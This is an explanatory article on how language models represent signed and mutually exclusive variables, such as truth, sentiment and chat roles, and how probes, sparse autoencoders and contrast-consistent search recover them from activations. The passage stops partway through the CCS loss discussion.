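# How signed and mutually exclusive variables are represented in language models and recovered from their activations

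## What are signed and mutually exclusive variables inside a model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers for each one. It then revises each list in a series of steps called layers. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. Even a very small model uses several hundred numbers per activation. One can picture each activation as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

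Interpretability researchers try to read variables from a model's activations. Some variables have two opposite values, such as whether a statement is true or false, or whether a noun is male or female. Others take exactly one of several values, such as whether a token in a chat comes from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool. The geometry of these variables in the activations depends a good deal on plus and minus signs.

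Mistakes about those signs have practical consequences. Suppose a company runs a monitor that should raise an alarm whenever its model represents a statement as false. If the engineers have the sign reversed, the monitor reports "true" when the model represents "false", and the more closely it tracks the variable, the more often it is wrong. Or suppose the method that found the variable split it into two detectors, one for truth and one for falsehood, and the engineers noticed only the truth detector. They need the falsehood detector for the alarm, because the truth detector reads zero on a false statement but may also read zero on text that is neither true nor false, such as a shopping list.

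### Concepts as directions

Most work in this area starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space. In symbols, an activation *h* is roughly

h = c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + residual

where *c* is a fixed offset, each *v* is the direction of one concept, and each coefficient *α* gives the amount of that concept in the token. The residual is whatever the listed concepts leave out. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, use a sum of this form and point out that nothing in it requires the coefficients to be positive. For a token about a monarch, the sign of one coefficient can make the difference between "king" and "queen".

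The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis holds that every feature a network uses is a linear direction. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list several counterexamples, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. The weak form holds only that some features are linear, and Lee and colleagues complain that it is so loose that hardly anything could refute it. To read off a particular variable, it is more useful to ask whether that variable lies along a direction in that model and at that layer.

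### Signed, one-sided and categorical variables

The existence of a direction doesn't determine which values its coefficient can take. A signed variable has two opposite sides, one represented by positive coefficients and the other by negative ones. The standard example is male and female. If *v* points from female to male, "king" gets a positive coefficient, "queen" gets a negative one, and "table" should get one near zero.

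A one-sided variable is either absent or present to some degree, and its coefficient is never negative. Whether a text is about an animal seems to be one such variable. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) observes that "animal" has no natural contrast, unlike "male", which contrasts with "female". Texts that are not about animals may be about tax law or volcanoes, and there is no reason they should all lie together at the far end of an axis. A poster on the same work, *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, states the idea precisely using the vectors the model has for the words it can output. If a linear representation of "is an animal" exists, then, measured from a suitable origin, the vector for every animal word has the same positive component along that direction, and the vector for every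 other word has a component of zero.

A categorical variable takes exactly one of K mutually exclusive values. For example, each token in a chat might come from the user, the assistant or a tool (a program whose output the model reads). If these three values are placed at the corners of a triangle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other two, and none lies between the others. If they are instead placed on a single axis, with the user at −1, the assistant at 0 and the tool at +1, a single cut-off can separate the user or the tool from the other two values, but not the assistant. The axis would also wrongly represent the assistant as halfway between a user and a tool.

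A variable's name does not always show whether it is signed or mutually exclusive. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) gives "pressure too high" and "pressure too low" as the two ends of one axis. That seems right, but pressure can also be normal, and a network could equally well treat low, normal and high as three mutually exclusive values.

### How researchers read and change a variable

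A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations with known labels. It computes a weighted sum and adds a constant:

score(h) = w·h + b

A positive probe score means one class and a negative score the other. A good probe shows that a linear readout can recover the information, but not that the model uses it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that even networks with random weights make many properties linearly readable.

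A probe's accuracy also depends on how its labels define the two sides. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a small model that learned Othello from game records. Linear probes for telling white stones from black ones were only 62 to 75 percent accurate. When the labels were changed to "my stone" and "your stone", accuracy at the fourth of seven layers rose to 99 percent. "Mine" means black when black is to move and white when white is to move, so the sign of the mine/yours axis flips from turn to turn if it is read as a black/white axis.

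The difference in means needs no training. One averages the activations of each class and subtracts:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

The result is a vector from the centre of one class to the centre of the other. Like a probe, the method needs labels, and it yields one direction for one concept named in advance.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a difference in means and a set of probe weights are different kinds of object, although both are lists of the same length and researchers often use one in place of the other. The difference in means is a displacement, while the probe weights are a rule for measuring. Multiplying the first coordinate of every activation by ten also multiplies the first entry of the difference in means by ten, but the first probe weight must be divided by ten to keep the scores the same. The angle between the two therefore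 depends on the scale chosen for each coordinate, which papers seldom state.

Steering changes a variable instead of reading it. While the model runs, one adds a multiple of a vector to its activations:

h′ = h + αv

If the variable is signed, a positive *α* pushes towards one side and a negative *α* pushes towards the other. Park and colleagues build this into their definition of a linear representation, which requires that adding a positive multiple of the vector make the concept more probable in the output and leave the probabilities of unrelated concepts unchanged. The size of *α* means little by itself because, as Yao and colleagues point out, some steering methods rescale their vectors to a common length and others do not, so the same *α* can produce pushes of very different sizes.

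All these methods begin with a concept that someone already had in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) begins with unlabelled activations and learns a large dictionary of directions from them. It has two halves, an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The encoder multiplies the activation *h* by a matrix *U*, adds a bias *b*, and applies ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder multiplies the resulting coefficients *z* by a matrix *D*, whose columns are the dictionary's directions, and adds a second bias *c*. The output *ĥ* should match *h*. Each direction, together with its coefficient, is called a latent. There are usually many more latents than dimensions. The largest SAEs that Wieciech and colleagues train have 32,768 latents for activations of 2,048 numbers.

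Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the coefficients, in the simplest version

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

with the directions held at length one, since otherwise longer directions and smaller coefficients would dodge the penalty. The penalty keeps most latents at zero on any given token, which makes them easier to interpret. An early example comes from Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. One of their latents responds almost only to apostrophes, and when they remove it from the activation, the token whose prediction suffers most is the "s" that so often comes next.

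A non-negative coefficient suits a feature such as an apostrophe, which is either present or absent, but it suits a variable such as male or female less well. The constraint is also optional. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, calls non-negativity "common but non-essential", and Wieciech and colleagues note that classical sparse coding, from which SAEs descend, allowed coefficients of both signs.

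### Two clusters on a line

Suppose each of a model's activations is a pair of numbers, either (1, 1), for every token of class A, or (7, 9), for every token of class B. The line through these two points has unit direction d = (0.6, 0.8). The points are 10 units apart, and their midpoint is (4, 5).

Here are three ways to write the same data as an offset plus coefficients times directions.

| Code | Offset | Directions | Coefficients for A | Coefficients for B |
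|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | (4, 5) | d | −5 | +5 |
| Split | (4, 5) | d and −d | 0 and 5 | 5 and 0 |
| One-ended | (1, 1) | d | 0 | 10 |

All three codes reconstruct both points exactly. For class B, the signed code gives (4, 5) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (7, 9). The split code does the same sum, with its second latent at zero. The one-ended code gives (1, 1) + 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (7, 9). For class A, the signed code subtracts 5*d*, the split code adds 5 times −*d*, and the one-ended code adds nothing to its offset, so all three give (1, 1).

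An ordinary SAE can produce both of the non-negative codes. Since *d*·*h* is 1.4 for class A and 11.4 for class B, the split code needs the latents ReLU(*d*·*h* − 6.4) and ReLU(6.4 − *d*·*h*), while the one-ended code needs only ReLU(*d*·*h* − 1.4). The spread in real clusters changes little. For the one-ended code, moving the offset to the outermost activation of class A keeps the coefficients non-negative.

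Each row of the table suggests a different description of the model. The signed row suggests one variable with two sides, the split row suggests two detectors, and the one-ended row suggests a single property that class B has and class A lacks. Reconstruction error is zero for all of them, so it can't be used to tell which description is right. Shi and colleagues make this point more generally, writing that several latent explanations can fit the same activations and that accurate reconstruction doesn't distinguish between them.

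When the two classes are equally common, the average sparsity penalty is the same for all three codes. The split code has a penalty of 5 on every token. The one-ended code has a penalty of 0 on half the tokens and 10 on the other half, which also averages 5. The signed code has a penalty of 5 too, if the penalty counts the size of a coefficient and ignores its sign. If three quarters of the tokens belong to class A instead, the average for the one-ended code drops to 2.5 while the others stay at 5, so the one-ended code has the lowest penalty. (Dorrell works out in general when one latent is enough and when the optimum has two.) This difference comes from the mix of texts that the researchers collected, because the model's two activations are the same in both cases.

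### What the data leave open

The table includes two of the things that activations alone may fail to determine. One is which end of the axis is positive. This sign ambiguity exists because reversing both the direction and the sign of every coefficient leaves their product unchanged, as (−5) × *d* equals 5 × (−*d*). It hardly arises with labels, because whoever trains a probe or subtracts two means decides which class is positive. A method without labels has no such choice to fix the sign. For dictionaries with signed coefficients, Yao and colleagues note that the usual sparsity penalty doesn't change when latents are reordered or when the signs of a latent and its direction are both reversed.

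Forbidding negative coefficients doesn't quite solve the problem, because the one-ended code has a mirror image that is equally exact and also has no negative coefficients. The mirror image has offset (7, 9), direction −*d*, and coefficients of 10 for class A and 0 for class B, so A becomes the property and B its absence.

The activations also don't determine where zero is. Moving the offset from (4, 5) to (1, 1) changes the coefficients from −5 and +5 to 0 and 10, which turns a signed variable into a one-sided one without changing any activation. A difference in means cannot detect this, since (7, 9) − (1, 1) is (6, 8) wherever the origin is. A probe can't detect it either, because its constant *b* absorbs the shift. Deciding whether A is the opposite of B or only its absence requires more evidence, such as texts to which the variable doesn't apply. If their activations fall halfway between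 the clusters, that suggests a signed variable, whereas if they fall in with class A, a one-sided variable seems more likely. This evidence is only suggestive, because such texts may differ from both classes in many other ways.

With K classes, the mean activation of each class can be written as a common offset plus a vector for that class, but the choice of offset is also arbitrary. Adding any vector *u* to all K class vectors and subtracting *u* from the offset leaves every mean unchanged. (Similarly, adding the same number to every class score doesn't change the output of a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities.) Suppose the means for user, assistant and tool tokens are (4, 1), (1, 4) and (1, 1). If the offset is the origin, the class vectors equal the means, and the cosine of the angle between user and assistant is 0.47. If the offset is the tool mean, the vectors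 become (3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 0), so user and assistant are at right angles and a tool token is represented as having neither property. If the offset is the average of the three means, (2, 2), the vectors are (2, −1), (−1, 2) and (−1, −1), and the cosine is −0.8. A report that two classes point in similar, unrelated or nearly opposite directions may therefore reflect only the choice of offset.

The most common way to remove this freedom is to take the average as the offset. Deviations from an average cancel, so the K centred vectors add up to zero. In the example, (2, −1) + (−1, 2) + (−1, −1) = (0, 0). Any K − 1 of the vectors therefore determine the last one, so together the K vectors span at most K − 1 dimensions. Three class means lie in a plane and four in a three-dimensional space, or in fewer dimensions if, for example, three of them fall on one line.

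With two classes, the same arithmetic puts the centred means at opposite ends of a single line. In the two-cluster example, they are (−3, −4) and (3, 4). Any two classes with different means would give exact opposites, including "about an animal" and "not about an animal". An antipodal pair that appears only after centring is therefore no evidence that the model represents the two classes as opposites.

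## How do networks arrange opposites and exclusive categories?

Subtracting their average makes any two classes look like opposites. A network can also learn to put two features at opposite ends of a line, sometimes for reasons unrelated to their meaning. The clearest demonstrations come from networks small enough to work through by hand.

### Two features on one line

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of features through a narrow layer and then recover the list. Each feature is one-sided. It is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

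h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where *x* is the list of features, *h* is the compressed activation, *b* is a bias and *x′* is the attempted reconstruction. Each column of the matrix *W* is the direction of one feature. When a network stores more features than it has dimensions, researchers call the arrangement superposition.

If a network maps two features, x₁ and x₂, to one dimension with weights +1 and −1 and no bias, the hidden value is *h* = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*).

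| Input | h | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.6) | −0.6 | (0, 0.6) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | (0.2, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |

Recovery is exact when only one feature is active, but this requires the ReLU. Without it, the first row would give (0.8, −0.8), a large error in the absent feature. When both features are active, they cancel, and the input (1, 1) becomes indistinguishable from an empty one.

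The network could instead give the whole dimension to the first feature and always output the average value of the second. Suppose the two features are independent, equally important and each active with probability *p*. The paired code makes errors only when both are active, and its expected squared error is p²/3. Giving the dimension to one feature leaves an error equal to the variance of the other, p/3 − p²/4, so pairing is better when *p* is below 4/7. At *p* = 0.1, the errors are about 0.003 and 0.031. Elhage and colleagues found that the best arrangement changes abruptly as the features' frequency and importance vary, both in their formulas and in the networks they trained.

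They also trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity, these networks used almost exactly half a dimension per feature, because the features had formed antipodal pairs. The features were independent and interchangeable, so the two features in a pair were not related in meaning. They only had to be rare enough to seldom occur together.

A language model might likewise represent unrelated features, such as apostrophes and volcanoes, in opposite directions. A researcher would then find apostrophes at one end of a line, volcanoes at the other and most text in the middle, and the activations along it would look just like those of a signed variable. An antipodal pair therefore does not prove that two features have opposite meanings, even when the network itself created the pair. Showing opposition requires evidence that the model treats one end as the reverse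 of the other.

### Features that exclude each other

The paired code fails only when both features are active, so it has no error for two features that never occur together. Elhage and colleagues tested this with two sets of two features in two dimensions, where only one member of each set could be active at a time. The networks placed the members of each set in opposite directions. When the members of a set always occurred together, the networks placed them at right angles, or side by side if there was too little room.

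Features that occur together can also merge. If a network has room for only one of two correlated features *a* and *b*, it stores (a + b)/√2 and drops the difference between them. In an experiment with three correlated pairs in two dimensions, all six features kept their own directions when they were active less than about 5 percent of the time. When they were active between about 25 and 50 percent of the time, the two features in each pair shared a single direction.

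The argument for opposite directions extends to larger sets of features. Three unit vectors pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle, at 120 degrees to one another, have pairwise dot products of −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with value *x*, the three sums before the ReLU are *x*, −*x*/2 and −*x*/2, and the output is exactly (*x*, 0, 0). Four features can be recovered the same way if their vectors point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron in three dimensions. The triangle and tetrahedron are both simplices, and an antipodal pair is the simplex for two features.

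Four mutually exclusive features can also fit into two dimensions, as two antipodal pairs at right angles, instead of forming a simplex. Every dot product between different features is then 0 or −1, so the ReLU again removes all the interference. A network could put "system" opposite "user" and "assistant" opposite "tool", although the roles themselves give no reason for that pairing. Knowing that K values are mutually exclusive is not enough to determine how many dimensions they occupy or which ones point in opposite directions.

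It is uncertain how much of this applies to large models. Elhage and colleagues think there is a good chance that the neat shapes are partly specific to their toy networks, whose features were synthetic and whose only task was to copy their input.

### Categories as corners of a simplex

Park and colleagues also arrive at simplices, but they start from what a language model must be able to do with its output. In its last step, a model has one vector *q* for the context and one vector *γ(y)* for each token *y* it could produce. The probability of *y* is proportional to exp(q·γ(y)), so adding a vector *v* to *q* changes the log of the ratio of *y₁*'s probability to *y₀*'s by v·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)).

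Angles between these vectors have no fixed meaning, because one can multiply all the token vectors by an invertible matrix and undo the change in the context vector without altering any probability. Park and colleagues use this freedom to choose coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to, lie at right angles. They call the resulting measure of angles the causal inner product. In practice they estimate it by whitening:

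g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ)

This stretches and squeezes the cloud of token vectors until it has the same spread in every direction.

In Park and colleagues' theory, a good "animal" vector *v* should make animal words more probable without favouring dogs over cats. By the rule for log ratios, v·(g(dog) − g(cat)) must then be zero, so all animal words have the same component along *v*. They set the length of the vector equal to that component, which gives each one-sided feature a magnitude as well as a direction. With magnitudes, it becomes meaningful to subtract one feature from another. The "bird" vector minus the "mammal" vector is the direction that changes mammals into birds, so on this account a signed contrast is a difference between two one-sided features.

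A categorical variable becomes a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one corner for each value. Park and colleagues prove that the polytope is a simplex if the values exclude each other and the model can produce every possible probability distribution over them. A line shows why the condition matters. Put user, assistant and tool at −1, 0 and +1, and let the context push along the line with strength *t*. The three scores are −t, 0 and t, so the probability of "assistant" is

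1 / (eᵗ + 1 + e⁻ᵗ)

which never exceeds one third. No push along the line can make "assistant" the likeliest value. If the corners form a triangle, a push at right angles to the side between user and tool raises "assistant" and leaves the ratio of the other two unchanged. The condition is demanding, though. Seven weekdays on a circle in a plane don't meet it, since a plane has too few dimensions for every distribution over seven values.

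The theory also covers categories within categories. Moving towards "animal" should not favour mammals over birds, so the "mammal" vector should equal the "animal" vector plus a vector perpendicular to it. Park and colleagues tested this on the output vectors of Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, and found largely similar results in LLaMA-3-8B. They used 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. Each category had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary.

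The researchers estimated each category's vector from 70 percent of its words and measured the remaining 30 percent on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. Held-out members came out near 1 and random words near 0. When the researchers shuffled the tokens' vectors, the held-out members also fell to about 0. The right angles between parent and child categories appeared under the causal inner product, but under the ordinary inner product the cosines were not close to zero.

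In another test, adding the plant-to-animal direction raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, and changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. This is limited evidence because the change is a dot product between fixed vectors, which is the same in every context, and because the estimates used all the words, including those measured in the test.

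### How much of the geometry is automatic?

Critics reran the same code on categories they had filled with random, unrelated objects, and on output vectors with random, untrained values. They found simplices in both cases. K points form a simplex unless they fit into fewer than K − 1 dimensions, which is extremely unlikely for a handful of vectors in a space of 2,048 dimensions, so finding a simplex gives almost no information about a category.

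The right angles have a similar problem, because whitening pushes token vectors towards being perpendicular. Suppose the vectors for "dog", "sandwich", "running", "France", "scientist" and "diamond" are perpendicular and have length one. A parent category contains all six, a child category contains only the first three, and each category is represented by the average of its vectors. The dot product of the parent with itself is 1/6, and so is the dot product of the child with the parent. The difference between child and parent is therefore perpendicular to the parent simply because the parent contains the child, even though neither category means anything.

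Park, the first author, replied to the critics with two controls. The first replaces the true parent with a randomly chosen category, and the right angle disappears. The second addresses containment by drawing a separate 70 percent sample of words for each category, so that the child's sample is no longer a subset of the parent's. The right angle then disappears for shuffled vectors but remains for the real ones. This is good evidence that the arrangement of Gemma's output vectors follows the WordNet hierarchy, beyond what high dimension and containment would produce.

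The evidence for the simplex is weaker. Park's reply says the main contribution is defining vectors with magnitudes, from which the polytope follows. The theory also makes a stronger prediction, that the words in a category cluster at its corner, but Park concedes that in practice they are somewhat dispersed. The plots use vectors estimated from all the words, so they don't show whether new words would fall near the same corners.

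In the same dispute, the critics argued that "joy" and "sadness" looked perpendicular, when opposites should point in opposite directions. Park replied that the critics had not estimated a vector for joy, then estimated one from their word lists. Its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22, so the two point in slightly similar directions. This is unsurprising if both vectors share a component for "emotion", as the theory predicts for two members of one category.

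### Geometry from word counts

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a possible explanation for the hierarchy in the output vectors, if it is real. Words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. Nava and Wyart assume that this tendency depends only on the distance between two words in the WordNet tree, and derive the geometry of word vectors that encode it.

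A small version shows how signs arise. Take the words "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", and score each pair by how strongly the words go together: 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 for two plants or two animals, and 0.2 for a plant with an animal. The main directions of variation are the eigenvectors of this table of scores:

| Direction | Flower | Tree | Bird | Fish | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
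| Shared | + | + | + | + | 1.9 |
| Plant or animal | + | + | − | − | 1.1 |
| Within plants | + | − | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Within animals | 0 | 0 | + | − | 0.5 |

The second direction gives plants and animals opposite signs, though they aren't opposites in any ordinary sense. This requires only two groups whose members occur mostly with others in the same group. The direction also has sign ambiguity, because reversing all its signs gives an equally good eigenvector. The last two rows have the same eigenvalue, so any rotation of them fits the table equally well. A method that finds directions of greatest variation may therefore return a mixture of the two contrasts, such as flower and bird against tree and fish.

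Nava and Wyart found this order, from coarse splits to fine ones, in simple word vectors and in Gemma 2B's output vectors, well above shuffled baselines. They then built artificial word vectors from the fitted co-occurrence curve alone and repeated Park and colleagues' test, including the separate 70 percent samples. The differences between child and parent were again nearly perpendicular to the parent. The result that withstood criticism is therefore still accurate as a description, but because word statistics are enough to produce it, it doesn't show that the model arranges concepts this way to control them separately. Nava and Wyart's derivation applies directly only to simple word vectors, and extending it to the training of a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) is still an open problem.

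Co-occurrence may not fully explain how models arrange concepts. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared 23 models from six families and report that co-occurrence statistics do not fully explain the similarities between them. When they scrambled the surrounding text, the similarities collapsed. Both results can be right, because Hu, Niu and Varma studied activations for words in context, while Nava and Wyart studied one fixed output vector per word.

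Park and colleagues' findings are also limited by the difference between activations and output vectors, since their whitening procedure works only at the final layer and their categories contain only single-token words. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies intermediate layers and multi-token names, such as "Babe Ruth" as a member of "baseball player". According to Nava and Wyart, the paper shows that a linear transformation can predict the activation of a general concept from that of a more specific one. This relation is less strict than a fixed right angle.

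The same method has produced simplices for languages. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied four Germanic and four Romance languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In all three models, the four languages of each family formed a tetrahedron-like shape, roughly perpendicular to the direction for the family as a whole. Four points nearly always form a tetrahedron, so the shape alone is no more informative here than it was for animals. Marinov and colleagues concede that whitening in many dimensions can produce near-right angles, and they put more weight on the exceptions. Directions for related languages overlapped more, and closer relatives sat nearer to each other within the tetrahedron. A random arrangement would not produce this pattern, but shared spelling might, because the vectors come from translated word pairs and related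 languages have many similar words.

A category can also be a region rather than a corner. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) describes a concept as a region where several attributes each pass a threshold. "Bird" might be the region for things that fly, have feathers and lay eggs. Two such regions can overlap, as "bird" and "predator" do for an eagle, and they exclude each other only if no point satisfies both sets of conditions. This suits everyday categories better than a list of strictly exclusive values, but it requires checking whether each pair of concepts is exclusive.

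### Uncertainty inside a triangle

A model can use the inside of a simplex to represent uncertainty. For example, a process might always be in one of three hidden states, A, B or C, and emit tokens that give clues about the state. An ideal observer tracks the probability of each state. These three probabilities, together called a belief state, add up to one, so each belief state is a point in a triangle. The observer is certain of the state at a corner and considers all three equally likely at the centre.

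Every new token moves the point. Suppose a token appears 80 percent of the time in state A and 10 percent of the time in each of the other two states. An observer who starts at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and sees this token moves to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). If the process may then change state, the point moves part of the way back before the next token arrives. For some processes, the points an observer can reach form a fractal.

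*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) describes an experiment with one such process, called Mess3. The researchers trained a transformer only to predict the next token, then looked for a linear projection from its final-layer activations to the triangle. The projected activations closely matched the predicted fractal, and closer matches went with better next-token predictions.

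Matching the fractal is much stronger evidence than finding three corners. Almost any three class averages form a triangle, but a linear projection has too few adjustable numbers to place a large set of activations correctly in a fractal by chance. However, the setting was artificial. The researchers knew the correct probabilities because they had designed the process, and nobody knows them for ordinary text.

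If a language model stores a categorical variable in this way, a point halfway between two corners means that either value is possible, whereas on a single axis it would mean that a third value holds. A probe designed for three tight clusters would misread many of the points between them.

### Sentiment as a signed axis

Positive and negative sentiment are opposites in meaning, so they are a fairer test of the signed variable than plants and animals are. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for a sentiment direction in the GPT-2 and Pythia models in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023). They used adjectives from simple film reviews and found the direction in five ways, including a difference in means, a linear probe, and two methods that don't use labels. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the five directions had pairwise cosine similarities between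 0.73 and 0.99, while their similarities with a random direction were at most 0.024.

On ordinary web text, negative words dominated one end of the axis and positive words the other, with neutral words in a wide band in the middle. A signed variable would produce this pattern, but so would two one-sided features in an antipodal pair. Tigges and colleagues interpret the wide neutral band as a sign of superposition.

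Negation gives better evidence of opposition. In 27 examples such as "don't doubt", Tigges and colleagues compared the sentiment coefficient of the negated word in the first and tenth layers. It changed sides in 78 to 100 percent of cases, depending on how they had found the direction. Two unrelated features that merely shared a line would have no reason to turn into each other when someone adds "don't". (Negation is a harder test for directions that are supposed to represent truth.)

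They also intervened on Pythia-1.4B by swapping only the sentiment coefficient, in a single layer, between paired positive and negative phrases from real film reviews. Swapping along a direction they had trained for its effect on the output reversed the model's classification 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 17.4 percent for the difference in means and 0.6 percent for a random direction. A direction that works well for reading a variable may therefore be much less effective for changing it.

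Removing the direction entirely eliminated 76 percent of the model's above-chance accuracy at classifying reviews, and removing it only at commas eliminated 36 percent. Commas have no sentiment of their own, but the model apparently uses them to store a summary of the preceding clause, so a search confined to emotional words would miss much of the variable.

More recent models give less uniform results. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, wrote about fifty short passages for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, averaged the activations for each of the nine, and took the direction along which the averages differed most. The method uses no positive or negative labels. To remove the direction, Radwan replaced each activation *h* with

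h − (h·v)v

where *v* has length one. The table gives accuracy on a standard set of film-review sentences, with the last column worked out on the assumption that guessing would score 50 percent.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 88.0% | 82.5% | 15% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.4% | 68.6% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 50.5% | 99% |

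Removing random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 percentage points on average, so the sentiment direction matters in all three models. Removing it reduced Qwen3-8B to chance, while Llama-3 kept most of its ability. Either Llama-3 also stores sentiment along other directions, or the nine averages gave a poor estimate of its sentiment direction, and the ablation can't show which.

It also doesn't show which end is positive, because replacing *v* with −*v* leaves the formula unchanged. It doesn't distinguish one signed variable from two one-sided features on the same line either, because it removes both ends at once.

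The direction of greatest variation may not represent sentiment. When Radwan applied the unlabelled method to recordings of brain activity, joy and fear fell on the same side, which suggests that the axis measured how intense an emotion was rather than how pleasant. A single direction also cannot represent many mutually exclusive values, and the method performed at or near chance in seven tests on categorical concepts such as classes of objects.

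## Can a probe trained without labels tell true from false?

Without labels, a method can find a sentiment axis but cannot determine which end is positive. The same problem arises for truth, where researchers have good reasons to avoid labels. Human labellers make mistakes, and on some questions nobody knows the answer. A probe trained on human labels may also learn to predict what people believe, which is not always what the model represents as true.

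Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The method relies on the rule that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

### How contrast-consistent search works

The method starts with yes-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?". For each question, the researchers write two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". Exactly one text in this contrast pair is true, but the probe is trained without labels marking which one. The researchers run both texts through the model and record the activation of the last token in each, *h⁺* for "Yes" and *h⁻* for "No".

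The most obvious difference between the two activations is the last word, and a probe could satisfy the logical rule simply by detecting it. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract from each activation the average for its half of the data:

h̃⁺ = h⁺ − μ⁺

h̃⁻ = h⁻ − μ⁻

For example, suppose that along some direction the word "Yes" adds 10, a true text adds 1 and a false text subtracts 1. When the right answer is yes, the text ending in "Yes" has the value 11 and the text ending in "No" has −1. When the right answer is no, the values are 9 and 1. If both kinds of question are equally common, the "Yes" texts average 10 and the "No" texts average 0. Subtracting these averages leaves (1, −1) when the answer is yes and (−1, 1) when it is no, so the values now depend only on whether each text is true. If the right answer were always yes, the averages would be 11 and −1, and subtracting them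 would leave 0 for every text.

The probe is a linear score followed by a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

p(h̃) = σ(w·h̃ + b)

Training adjusts *w* and *b* to minimize the following loss, averaged over all pairs, where *p⁺* and *p⁻* are the outputs for the two halves of a pair.

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, is low only when the smaller output is near 0. The outputs 0.5 and 0.5 have a total loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 have a total loss of 0.01.

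To answer a question, one averages *p⁺* and 1 − *p⁻* and checks whether the result exceeds 0.5. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out that this happens exactly when *p⁺* is larger than *p⁻*, which means

w·(h̃⁺ − h̃⁻) > 0

The constant *b* cancels, so the answer depends only on the direction of the difference between the two activations. Fry and colleagues also advise against treating the outputs as probabilities. In one model, outputs from the part that reads the question looked much more confident than those from the part that writes the answer, but their accuracy was 52 percent, compared with 98 percent for the part that writes the answer.

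Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Averaged over five models, its accuracy was 71.2 percent. Asking the models directly, with their answers adjusted to split evenly between the two options, gave 67.2 percent, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. When a series of absurd answers preceded each question, one model's direct accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while that of CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The prefix may have confused the model, since correct answers in front of the question had a similar effect, so this result may not show that CCS can recover the truth when a model writes falsehoods.

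### Why the loss leaves the sign open

Reversing the signs of *w* and *b* changes every output from *p* to 1 − *p*, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). The consistency term then becomes

[(1 − p⁺) − p⁻]² = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

which is what it was before. The confidence term becomes

min(1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)² = (1 − max(p⁺, p⁻))²

If the two outputs add up to exactly 1, subtracting each from 1 swaps them, so this term is also unchanged. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.1 and 0.9, and the loss is still 0.01.

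When consistency is only approximate, the two losses can differ. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.3 have a loss of 0.13, and the reversed outputs, 0.1 and 0.7, have a loss of 0.05. This is no help in finding the truth, because the loss is merely lower when both outputs are low. If the two activations in each pair lie at equal distances on either side of zero along *w*, one can reverse *w* and keep *b*, which just swaps the two outputs and leaves the loss exactly as it was. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, remove the preference for low outputs by changing the confidence term to

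min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

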